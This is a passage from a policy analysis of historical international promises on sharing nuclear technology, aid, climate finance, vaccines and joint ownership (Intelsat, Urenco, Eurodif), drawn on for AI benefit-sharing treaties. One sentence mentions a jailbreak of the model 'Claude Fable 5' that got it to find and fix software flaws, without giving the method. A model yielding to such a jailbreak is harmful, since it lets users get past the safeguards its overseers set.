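The nuclear powers badly wanted other countries to sign the treaty because they feared that without it there might be dozens of nuclear-armed states. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 such states, compared with today's nine. Countries such as West Germany, Italy, Japan and Sweden had the industry to build a bomb, and non-nuclear states used the negotiations to strengthen Article IV and limit the treaty's first term to 25 years. Any member can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

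North Korea won concessions by threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended it, and in 1994 the United States promised to arrange two large power reactors for it. Poor countries that kept to the treaty without threatening to leave received nothing comparable. The reactors were never finished, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. More recently, BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* lists South Korea, Japan and Saudi Arabia among the countries that Washington worries might develop the option of a weapon. That option also gives a country bargaining power, as long as it never builds the weapon.

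The members gave up part of their leverage in 1995, when the treaty's first term ended and they extended it indefinitely. In return they got a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States blocked agreement at the 2015 conference over a proposal for a meeting on creating that weapons-free zone. A short renewable extension would have let the members ask at each renewal whether the nuclear powers had kept their promises.

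However, most members also had reason to stay because the treaty keeps their neighbours from getting the bomb. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence of Article IV's worth than it might seem. Kenya could not have built a weapon, and it benefits when few other countries build one, whether or not anyone sends it a reactor.

States without frontier AI can make only much weaker threats. Few could afford the roughly $500 billion that Leicht estimates a competitive model would cost, and a state that started late would have to catch up with models that kept improving. A bomb of 1960s design would still deter an attacker today, but an AI model two years behind the best one may be worth little against it. A country that stopped training models for ten years under an AI treaty could not recover its position by withdrawing with three months' notice.

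Recipients may still have some leverage. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea hold several of the chokepoints in the chip supply chain that Belfield relies on. And if dangerous models keep getting cheaper to train each year, many more governments could eventually build one, and the leaders would need their consent to prevent that, much as in 1968. The need for their consent would last only until the leader could detect and stop such projects without anyone's help, so recipients should bargain for early delivery and for a treaty that expires unless they renew it.

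### When the exception covers everything

The right of access to peaceful nuclear technology has an exception for technology that can also make weapons, and suppliers have kept widening it since 1974. It now largely covers enrichment and reprocessing, which has taken away countries' independence from suppliers. Countries have kept most of the everyday benefits, because the exception mostly leaves out cancer treatment, crop research and ordinary power reactors. A radiotherapy machine, for example, cannot enrich uranium.

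AI may not divide so neatly into peaceful and dangerous uses. The same general model can help a doctor read scans and a hacker break into a hospital. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak behind the June order against Claude Fable 5 got the model to find and fix software flaws, which a useful programming assistant has to do. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment as a percentage, and 4 per cent is clearly different from 90, but nobody has a comparable scale for the danger of a model. As models become more capable, a cautious or self-interested supplier can exclude more of them as too dangerous to share, until the right to peaceful use covers only models that countries could get without a treaty.

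Some of this is unavoidable, but a treaty could limit the harm an exception does to the recipient. It could let suppliers withhold particular capabilities while requiring them to keep the rest of the service running. It could also give each refusal an expiry date and let a panel that includes recipient states decide whether to renew it. Like the fuel bank, it could set up a reserve under international control, in this case of computing power and an older, well-tested model. Someone would have to pay to replace the chips and the model every few years, because they age much faster than uranium. If a supplier cut off a Kenyan hospital, the hospital could switch to the reserve the same day and keep treating patients while the panel considered the case.

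## What became of rich countries' finance and technology pledges

Nuclear suppliers had a good reason to hold back because sharing could spread the bomb. That reason mostly doesn't apply to the money, ordinary technology and vaccines that rich countries have promised poorer ones. Six of these promises since 1970 have had very different results. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada are likely to be recipients of AI's gains, but they were promisers in most of these older cases, so the record also covers how middle powers treat less powerful countries.

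### Aid: 0.7 per cent of national income

In October 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted a strategy under which each economically advanced country would "exert its best efforts" to give 0.7 per cent of its national product in official aid by the middle of the decade. Sweden and the Netherlands met the target on time, and Norway and Denmark met it a few years later. The United States never accepted the target, and the donors as a group have stayed below 0.4 per cent since.

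The main donors in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gave $174.3 billion in aid in 2025, or 0.26 per cent of their combined national income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The share had been 0.34 per cent in 2024. Aid fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms, the largest fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent, which accounted for three-quarters of the total fall. Britain cut its aid by 10.8 per cent, Japan by 5.6 per cent, and South Korea and Canada by 2.3 per cent each. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than 0.7 per cent of their national income. If the donors together had given 0.7 per cent, aid would have come to about $470 billion, almost $300 billion more than they gave.

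This weakens the argument that a very rich promiser will pay a small share because it will hardly notice the cost. The donor economies are several times larger than they were in 1970, but they give a smaller share of their income. They grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025, while aid fell by nearly a quarter. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) projects that aid will fall another 6.9 per cent in 2026, to 0.23 per cent of income, and that the share will be 0.21 per cent by 2028. If donors kept giving the same share of income as in 2025, aid would be 4.4 per cent higher in 2028 than in 2025, but on current plans it will be 9.9 per cent lower. The OECD calls the cuts "policy choices".

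Ability to pay does not explain who keeps the promise. Sweden has a lower income per head than the United States but gives 0.85 per cent of its income in aid, while the United States gives about 0.1 per cent. The two countries differ in R, the value the promiser places on keeping its word, and R can change when the government does. In 2015 the British Parliament wrote the 0.7 per cent target into law, but this added nothing to L, the penalty for breaking the promise, because the act only requires a minister to explain a missed target to Parliament and gives the courts no role. The government cut aid to 0.5 per cent from 2021 and has since announced a cut to 0.3 per cent by 2027 to pay for defence.

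A fair objection is that a country with a windfall might feel rich in a way that one growing at 2 per cent a year does not. The aid given by Gulf states after the oil price rises of the 1970s offers some support for this. The World Bank estimates that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave an average of about 1.5 per cent of their combined income in aid between 1973 and 2008, twice the UN target. But much of it went to other Arab states, above all those facing Israel, and the donors became less generous when oil prices fell. Sudden wealth may well make a promiser more generous, but recipients in which it has no political interest may get little.

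Donors also choose what to count and whom to help. About $23 billion of the 2025 total paid for hosting refugees inside the donor countries. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in direct aid, including money from EU institutions, while the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. The case for helping Ukraine was strong, but the 1970 target did not reserve a share for the poorest countries.

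Countries that planned on receiving the money are now in trouble. Malawi pays for about 60 per cent of its health spending with outside money, and the OECD expects direct health aid to Malawi to fall by 50.8 per cent between 2024 and 2026. Dennis and colleagues feared that states receiving AI benefits could become dependent in the same way.

### Climate finance: $100 billion a year

At the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, developed countries committed to a goal of jointly mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries. This pledge had a sum and a date, which most AI pledges lack. But the countries never divided the sum among themselves, so no single country could be in breach, and they did not define "mobilising".

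Donors met the $100 billion climate finance goal two years late by the official count. The total was about $83 billion in 2020 and first passed the goal in 2022, at $115.9 billion, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). It rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024. The figure for 2025, the last year of the pledge, will not be available before 2027.

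Oxfam, the development charity, put the true value of the 2022 climate finance at $28 billion to $35 billion. Most of the difference from the OECD's higher figure comes from loans. The OECD counts a loan at its full amount, while Oxfam counts only what the borrower saves compared with borrowing at market rates. Oxfam also leaves out private investment and counts only part of the money for projects that have aims besides climate.

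If a government lends $100 million for a railway that will also cut emissions, the official total may include the full amount, depending on how the lender reports it. Oxfam would count $15 million if the cheap terms are worth $30 million to the borrower and half of the railway's purpose is climate. The OECD's method fits the wording of the 2009 pledge better, since a loan does mobilise money, but Oxfam's is closer to what most people would mean by sharing. Negotiators could have settled the counting method in a paragraph in 2009, but they might then have had to agree on a smaller number.

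Inflation has also reduced the value of the pledge. Adjusted for American consumer prices, the 2024 total of $136.7 billion was worth about $93 billion in 2009 money, so donors have still not delivered what $100 billion would have bought when they promised it. In 2024 they committed to a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, which developing countries consider insufficient, according to eNCA's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*. At 2.5 per cent inflation, $300 billion in 2035 would be worth about $229 billion in 2024 prices. Inflation does not erode pledges set as a percentage, such as the aid target or the Windfall Clause, in this way.

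Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* reports that low-income countries received only 7 per cent of the total, and that public finance is mostly loans. The amount going to low-income countries fell from $11.1 billion in 2022 to $9.6 billion in 2024, even though the total grew by more than $20 billion. Private finance drove the latest rise, growing 33 per cent while public finance fell slightly, and private investors presumably prefer countries that can repay.

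Still, rich countries took this promise more seriously than the aid target, even though nobody could enforce either. They had a number to reach, the OECD published a count, and developing countries could raise the shortfall every year at talks where rich countries wanted them to cut emissions. I suspect the yearly talks mattered most.

### Technology for the poorest countries

In 1994 developing countries accepted worldwide rules on patents and copyright, the TRIPS agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under Article 66.2, developed countries "shall provide incentives" to their companies and institutions to encourage technology transfer to the least developed countries. The duty is binding, but it sets no amount or deadline, and a government can meet it with almost any incentive, even if no technology is transferred.

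Since 2003 developed countries have had to report each year on what they do under the article. Suerie Moon, a specialist in global health policy, studied the reports for 1999 to 2007. Some countries had reported irregularly or not at all, and the WTO had no agreed definition of technology transfer or even of a developed country. Fewer than a quarter of the almost 300 programmes in the reports transferred technology specifically to the least developed countries. Many of the others were ordinary aid projects or served developing countries in general.

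The WTO can authorise a member that wins a dispute to restrict imports from the loser, but this is useless to a country like Malawi, whose market is too small for the European Union to miss. No least developed country has brought a case under Article 66.2. These countries have gained more from delays to their own obligations. WTO members have repeatedly postponed the date by which least developed countries must apply most of the rules, now to 2034, which required no money or effort from rich countries.

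### COVAX

The World Health Organization and two vaccine bodies, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy Covid vaccines for many countries at once and share them out by population. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. By then it had shipped a little over 900 million, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Rich countries got vaccines first because they had signed purchase contracts first. The United States, Britain and the EU ordered from manufacturers in mid-2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work, while COVAX was still raising money. Canada ordered enough to vaccinate its people several times over. Canada and Britain had also paid into COVAX, and in 2021 both took some of its scarce doses, as they were entitled to do.

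COVAX had also relied heavily on one factory, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government held back exports until that autumn. As with the order against Claude Fable 5, a government's intervention kept a willing supplier from delivering. Export restrictions affected rich customers too. In March 2021, Italy used an EU export rule to block 250,000 doses that Australia had ordered.

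The G7 countries promised large donations of Covid-19 vaccines in June 2021, but many of the doses arrived late, in small batches or close to their expiry date. The donations were a trivial expense next to what the pandemic was costing these governments. But to share early, they would have had to give up places in the queue for vaccines while their own voters were dying, so the promise was hardest to keep when it was due. A promise to share scarce computing power could run into the same problem.

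### The ozone fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the CFCs then used in refrigerators and aerosols. China and India stayed out at first. Both expected to build many millions of refrigerators, and using the old chemicals in them could have undone much of what rich countries achieved by giving those chemicals up. The American government opposed a new fund to pay for their switch, but gave way shortly before the 1990 London meeting that created it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

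The London amendment tied developing countries' duty to phase out the chemicals to rich countries' duty to provide money and technology. Developing countries had ten extra years, and their ability to comply, in the treaty's words, "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation". A developing country that cannot meet its targets because the money or technology has not arrived can notify the treaty's secretariat. The parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and until then nobody can start proceedings against that country for non-compliance.

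Developed countries pay into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund broadly in proportion to their UN dues and renew the total every three years. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the spending, which requires a majority in each group. Donors have paid the vast majority of what they owed, more than $4 billion so far, and developing countries had largely stopped making and using CFCs by 2010.

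Technology came less readily than money. The amendment also promised technology on "fair and most favourable conditions", but Indian companies that wanted to make a CFC replacement complained that the foreign owners of the technology refused to license it or asked far too much. The fund could pay to convert factories but had no power to make companies sell their know-how.

The arrangement also cost the rich countries very little. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, about $320 million a year, which is less than 0.2 per cent of what the same countries spent on aid in 2025. Rich countries would also have suffered from a thinner ozone layer, whereas they would not suffer if a poor country received no share of AI profits.

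### Influenza vaccines

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories. An Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia expected its own people would be unable to afford it. Scientists need fresh samples to track the virus and make vaccines, so the refusal worried much richer countries. Four years of talks led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011.

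The framework is a non-binding resolution, but companies sign binding contracts under it. Companies that use the WHO's network pay a yearly contribution and sign advance supply agreements, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*. The standard contract, WHO's *SMTA 2*, requires vaccine makers to choose at least two options from a list. One is to donate at least 10 per cent of their production to the WHO as it comes off the line during a pandemic, and another is to reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO may negotiate a figure between 5 and 20 per cent.

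By its fifteenth year, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework had produced more than 100 contracts, covering about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, and had collected $350 million from industry, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. Some of the contracts are with research institutions that receive samples, not with manufacturers. If the world's factories could make 4 billion doses in a pandemic year, 11 per cent would be 440 million doses.

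Like the Windfall Clause, these contracts fix a share of something that does not exist yet, and companies sign them when doing so requires little of them. In return, companies get the samples they need. Vaccine makers sell to governments every year and cannot easily walk away from them.

The main promise is untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The contract binds the company but not its government, which could still block exports of the doses. COVAX suggests that some governments would. Spreading the contracts over manufacturers in many countries lowers the risk that one export ban stops the whole supply.

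### What the kept promises had in common

| Pledge | Sum and date | What happened | Who counts | What recipients can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid, 1970 | 0.7% of income by 1975 | 0.26% in 2025 | OECD, from donors' own figures | Complain |
| Climate finance, 2009 | $100 billion a year by 2020 | Reached in 2022 by the official count | OECD; Oxfam disagrees | Raise it at yearly climate talks |
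| TRIPS Article 66.2, 1994 | None | Few programmes that fit the duty | The donors themselves | Bring a trade case they could hardly use |
| COVAX, 2020 | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | A little over 900 million | COVAX's partners | Complain |
| Ozone fund, 1990 | Assessed shares, renewed every three years | Mostly paid | A committee with equal votes | Invoke the missing money if they miss their own targets |
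| Influenza contracts, 2011 | 5 to 20% of output in a pandemic | Yearly payments made; vaccine supply untested | WHO | Enforce the contracts through the WHO, or hold back samples |

The ozone fund and the influenza contracts gave each payer a definite obligation, while the climate goal and COVAX set a collective total. In the ozone and influenza cases, the recipients also had something the payers needed and could not get elsewhere, and they could withhold it again later. China kept its leverage after joining the ozone treaty because its duty to phase out CFCs still depended on payment. By contrast, the poorest WTO members accepted the patent rules in return for an incentive they had no practical way to demand.

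Six cases cannot prove that these features caused the payments. Governments may agree to strict terms only when they already intend to pay. The two commitments with the better records were also the cheapest. The influenza payments average about $25 million a year across an entire industry, and it is unclear whether any government would have accepted the ozone fund's rules for $100 billion. Article 66.2 was also cheap, though, and it did badly. Conversely, donors exceeded the climate goal, by the official count, without any enforcement.

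### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments have spent the past five years trying to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but left its system for sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex. Under Article 12, each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract that gives the WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of its production in a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices.

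The promise specifies what share companies owe and what triggers the obligation. The WHO's director-general decides when an emergency has begun, so companies cannot delay the trigger. But the agreement leaves the annex to define "participating manufacturer", and a company that never takes part may owe nothing. Third World Network (2025), which campaigns for developing countries, called the 20 per cent target weakly framed. On technology, the agreement uses the familiar wording that transfers happen "as mutually agreed".

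The dispute is mainly over when companies must sign contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, mostly African and other developing ones, proposed standard contracts that anyone would accept before getting pathogen samples or genetic data, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). The EU and other industrialised countries replied that full obligations from the first stage of research would slow it, burden small companies and drive users to sources outside the system. The objection has some merit, because open access to the Covid virus genome, which Chinese scientists published in January 2020, was part of the reason vaccines came so quickly.

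James Love, who directs the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, suggests leaving the data open and requiring a company to sign a contract before it can sell a resulting product in a given country. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network objects that a company approached years later "can just say no" (KBIA, *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'*, 2026). Love's proposal could work if the governments of large, rich markets required the contract, because no vaccine maker would give up Europe. But those same governments bought first in 2020, and in an emergency they would be under pressure to waive the requirement to get their own doses sooner.

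Members missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year. The new mandate expressly includes drawing up legally binding contracts, which Buder thinks makes it harder to leave the benefits voluntary. In July the African countries and the EU proposed rival models. Both include binding contracts and a laboratory network under the WHO, but the African model keeps samples and raw data under the control of the country that supplied them, while the EU's builds on existing databases and offers easier access.

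The September round brought some convergence on definitions and laboratories but no consensus, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The ninth round ended on 13 November with what negotiators called significant progress, but again produced no final text. They plan three more rounds, in January, February and March, according to *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (Boursorama, 2026). Countries cannot start ratifying the agreement until the annex is adopted, which negotiators hope will happen in May 2027, so the agreement's 20 per cent provision does not yet bind anyone.

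The United States left the WHO and is not taking part. It has been signing agreements with individual countries, some of which trade pathogen data for health aid. Moon, who studied the TRIPS reports and now co-directs a global health centre in Geneva, compares these deals to termites in the wood of a house under construction. A country that has just lost half its health aid may find such a deal hard to refuse. But each deal gives the United States a source of samples outside the WHO system, and weakens the threat Indonesia used in 2007, to withhold samples.

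## What joint ownership secured in Intelsat, Urenco and Eurodif

In the cases so far, one side owned the money or the technology and promised part of it to the other. A recipient can also become a part-owner, with votes, a share of the profits and sometimes some of the equipment on its own soil. Governments tried this in three international organisations founded between 1964 and 1973. Intelsat ran communications satellites, while Urenco and Eurodif enriched uranium for power stations.

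### What Intelsat's members paid and received

The United States launched the first communications satellite in 1958 and was far ahead of Europe in the technology. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors, to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and most of Western Europe founded Intelsat to own the system, which Comsat managed for them.

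Each Intelsat member had a quota, based on its expected share of long-distance telephone traffic, that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The founders estimated the costs at $200 million, so Britain, with a quota of 8.4 per cent, owed $16.8 million and Japan, with 2 per cent, owed $4 million. Members also paid for the satellite capacity they used. These charges covered running costs and a return on capital, which went back to the members in proportion to their quotas. A country that used little capacity relative to its quota could therefore earn money from other countries' calls.

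Membership also brought contracts and knowledge. When bids were equal in quality, price and timing, Intelsat had to spread its contracts among the members' companies roughly according to quota. Under the founding agreement, reprinted in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), members paid no royalties on data from Intelsat's contracts but could use it only for Intelsat's own system, and the data did not cover rockets. This access was narrower than suggested by *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that proposes a similar organisation for AI, which lists free access to inventions and technical data among the benefits.

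France and West Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, but in the early 1970s they still needed an American rocket to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it on condition that they did not use it commercially. Symphonie flew in 1974 on those terms, and Europe went on to develop its own rocket, Ariane.

### Who could outvote whom

The United States started with 61 of Intelsat's 100 votes. (Forethought gives 60.1, but the agreement's annex lists 61.0.) The founders' quotas shrank in proportion as other countries joined, but the newcomers together could never hold more than 17 per cent, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

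| | Votes in 1964 | Votes if newcomers filled their 17 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 50.6 |
| 15 European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17 |

Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. On 14 subjects, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and the price of capacity, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5. The United States therefore needed 12.5 votes from its allies on these subjects, and the allies could not decide them alone.

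The United States had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. Together those three countries had 8.5 votes, four short of what the United States needed, so some Europeans had to agree too. Italy (2.2 votes) and Switzerland (2) would have been enough, without the larger European countries. The Europeans could block a decision that everyone else supported only if they stayed almost completely united.

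Even a united Europe could only delay the decisions the United States cared about most. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days on the satellites for the first global system, or on the budgets, contracts and launches for building it, the number of votes the United States needed beyond its own fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them, so with all three the United States could overrule every European government. If it lost even one of them, it needed a European vote, and Britain's 8.4 votes were not quite enough on their own.

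The lower threshold applied only to the first phases of the system, which the founders hoped to finish in 1967. Later decisions needed 12.5 votes however long members disagreed. By then new members were joining, and if they filled their 17 per cent and had seats on the committee, the United States could pass any decision with their votes and none from the founders. The members came to include Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia and Ghana, according to the UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (1964). Together such countries could decide a close vote, but only in favour of the American position, since nothing passed without the United States.

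In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously. The thresholds probably still affected what members proposed, because everyone knew how a vote would end.

### Why the United States shared control

The United States could have built the system alone. Comsat had raised $200 million from investors, as much as Intelsat's total estimated cost, and had ordered the first satellite before the other governments signed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. Forethought finds no substantial foreign pressure behind the American decision to share.

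One motive for Intelsat was the Cold War. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and President Kennedy wanted a victory that newly independent countries would notice. Imposing a system on them would have undermined that aim. His administration also wanted to forestall the telephone company AT&T, which was planning satellites that would mainly have served the profitable traffic between America and Europe.

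The United States also depended on other countries in ways unrelated to technology. Every satellite call needs a ground station at the other end, so foreign governments had to build stations or let Americans build them. The international body that allocates radio frequencies gave each country one vote. In the first section's inequality, V was large despite the overwhelming American lead in technology, so the United States did not have a decisive advantage.

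Both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans therefore asked for a promise to renegotiate, and the Americans gave it in exchange for control during the first years, when Intelsat would choose its satellites. Ikenberry gives a similar account of why a victor restrains itself. A leader that expected its advantage to grow would have had little reason to accept the same deal.

### Keeping the promise to renegotiate

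Intelsat's interim agreement promised permanent arrangements and set dates for them. A committee had to recommend the arrangements by 1 January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months, and the members would aim to have new agreements in force by 1 January 1970. Every member had to have a chance to influence general policy. But the text set no new voting shares, and the interim agreement stayed in force until something replaced it. The United States could therefore have kept its majority by not agreeing to a replacement, and its negotiators had hoped to make the interim period last as long as possible.

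The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened the following February. Governments agreed on a text in May 1971, only after three conferences and a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia. The permanent agreements took effect about three years late, on 12 February 1973 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981).

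Intelsat's permanent agreements capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much of the system the United States used. Intelsat's own staff took over management of the satellites from Comsat after a transition that lasted until 1979. A new assembly gave every country one vote. On the board, which took the main business decisions, the other members could overrule the United States for the first time. A proposal could pass with either two-thirds of the weighted votes from at least four members or the support of all but three members, regardless of their voting shares.

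The United States could have blocked the new agreements almost to the end, because they needed approval from two-thirds of the member states, holding two-thirds of the quotas, and it held more than half of the quotas itself. Leaders seldom give up a majority that nobody can take from them, but by then the United States had already got most of what it wanted, since Intelsat's satellites covered every continent in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. The United States was also losing little money, because Comsat kept its investment, and Comsat still had the largest single vote. The Soviet Union had just set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, which could have gained members if the United States had broken its word.

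### Competition and privatisation

For over a decade Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications. The permanent agreements made it easier for members to set up separate systems, and from the 1970s they did, first for domestic traffic and then for regions such as Europe and the Arab countries. In the 1980s the United States began to license private American competitors, and in the 1990s fibre-optic cables took most of Intelsat's telephone traffic between fixed points.

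Poor countries benefited from this competition for a while, even where no competitor served them. Intelsat's rules required it to charge all countries the same price for the same service, so when competition forced prices down on busy routes, they also fell on routes with few calls and no other supplier. Rich members grew less willing to support this arrangement, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to court poor countries. In 2000 Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to American customers unless it privatised, and the members turned it into a private company in 2001.

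After that, service to poor countries depended on contracts. The company promised eligible customers in poor and thinly served countries capacity at capped prices until 2013, and the members kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO, to supervise it. Undersea cables had by then reached most coastal African countries, so the end of the price guarantee probably did less harm than it would have in 1980. Private equity firms later bought the company and loaded it with debt. It filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and SES, a Luxembourg satellite operator, bought it in 2025. The members' votes had protected poor countries for 37 years, but the members lost those votes once the richest among them stopped wanting the voting system.

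### Urenco

Urenco has had no dominant member. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate its isotopes, when they agreed to combine their work in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), allows each country to hold an equal interest in the joint company and gives each one vote on a committee that makes all its decisions unanimously.

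The committee decides on exports of equipment and knowledge, changes of ownership and the location of major plants. Urenco must also use its "best endeavours" to fill every enrichment order from a customer in a member country, and it must fill the order if that country provides any extra money needed for new capacity. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty's promise of peaceful technology is less definite.

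Each Urenco member also has a plant on its own territory, at Capenhurst in Britain, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. If Britain and Germany tried to cut off the Netherlands, the Almelo plant would still be running on Dutch soil, under Dutch law. In the longer run the Dutch would need new centrifuges, which come from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), owned equally by Urenco and the French company Orano. ETC keeps the designs secret even from the companies that run the plants (Hibbs and Rengifo 2013, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*).

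The veto worked when the owners wanted to sell. By 2013 the British government wanted money for its third, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE, which share the German third, had lost interest in nuclear power after Germany decided to abandon it. Britain said it would proceed only once the Dutch and German governments had agreed, according to Reuters' *UK says to proceed with plans to sell Urenco stake*. The Dutch government then asked for the right to approve new shareholders, take away their votes and dismiss directors who endangered security. The other owners said no buyer would accept this. The sale never happened, and Urenco's *Governance* still lists the three equal shareholdings.

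The German third may now change hands after all. Käckenhoff and Hansen (2026) report in *Medien* that the German state plans to buy it, and that the draft budget had included an unexplained €4 billion for buying energy companies. Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that Berlin acted at Britain's request and partly to prevent an American purchase. If so, Britain and Germany now want to keep out even an American buyer, although both accepted in 2013 that new owners might buy in on certain conditions.

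In June 2026 Britain tested the limits of the veto by asking Urenco to help it make fuel for its nuclear submarines. The treaty forbids Urenco to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, but not for submarine reactors. Britain could also build a separate military plant outside Urenco. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) concludes that the treaties give the partners no legal power to stop such a plant, though they could vote inside ETC against supplying its centrifuges. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Urenco was "obliged to cooperate". According to taz's *Deutscher Urananreicherer*, the German government told Mareike Hermeier, an opposition MP, that Britain did not plan to use uranium enriched in Germany. Hermeier argues that the treaty's unanimity rule gives Germany a veto, and wanted to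 know what position the government had taken with Britain.

Pooling the technology also helped it spread. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, stole centrifuge designs that secret programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran later used.

### Eurodif

France and several partners founded Eurodif in 1973 to avoid that danger. It had one plant, in the south of France, and only France had access to the technology. The other owners put up money and bought enriched uranium in return. Eurodif operated under French law alone, without an international treaty like Urenco's.

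Under the Shah, Iran held an indirect 10 per cent share of Eurodif through its 40 per cent stake in Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif. In 1974 Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, which entitled it to buy 10 per cent of the output. In 1977 it paid $180 million in advance for enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

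The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government had no interest in nuclear power at first, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Eurodif never delivered any uranium to Iran. Iran demanded its loan back with interest, while the French companies claimed compensation for Iran's cancelled orders.

The dispute was over money that Iran had already handed to the other side. French companies asked French courts to freeze the repayments as security for their claims. In 1982 the Paris appeal court refused, on the grounds that the repaid money would be a foreign state's public funds and therefore immune. France's highest civil court overturned the ruling, according to the law report *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*.

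France repaid $330 million of the loan under an agreement that also sent the dispute to arbitration. *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*, in the oil-industry newsletter MEES, reports that Iran's parliament approved the arbitration in May 1987. France had also been negotiating the release of hostages held in Lebanon by groups close to Iran, and many accounts link the repayment to those talks. In a related case in October 1991, arbitrators in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay three French companies about $716 million for a power station it had cancelled.

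The two governments settled at the end of 1991. Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and the French companies got compensation, partly through an export insurer. Based on American consumer prices, $1 billion in 1974 was worth about $2.8 billion in 1991, so Iran recovered only around 60 per cent of the purchasing power it had lent.

By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France refused to deliver it, saying that the contract had expired in 1990, although Iran still held its indirect share. Iran's complaint about unreliable suppliers stems from this refusal. But Iran had cancelled first, and France could reasonably say that it no longer owed anything. The case is better evidence of how little a minority share is worth after relations break down. Iran went on to enrich its own uranium, using centrifuge designs stolen from Urenco.

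### A share and a hold

| Owner | What it owned | What it could withhold | What it secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in Intelsat | 8.4 per cent of the satellites; its own ground stations | Ground stations, telephone traffic, votes on radio frequencies | Service, profits and, from 1973, a say that the United States could not override alone |
| The Netherlands in Urenco | A third of the company; a plant at Almelo | Consent to exports, sales and new plants; the output of its plant | Enriched uranium and control over who joins |
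| Iran in Eurodif | About 10 per cent, through Sofidif | After 1979, almost nothing | Most of its money back, late and worth less; no uranium |

Iran's leverage was greatest in 1974, when Eurodif needed capital. Iran paid before the plant was built, and by the time the plant began producing uranium, France could sell that uranium to someone else. The Netherlands has kept its leverage in Urenco, because the other two owners need its vote on every major decision for as long as the treaty lasts.

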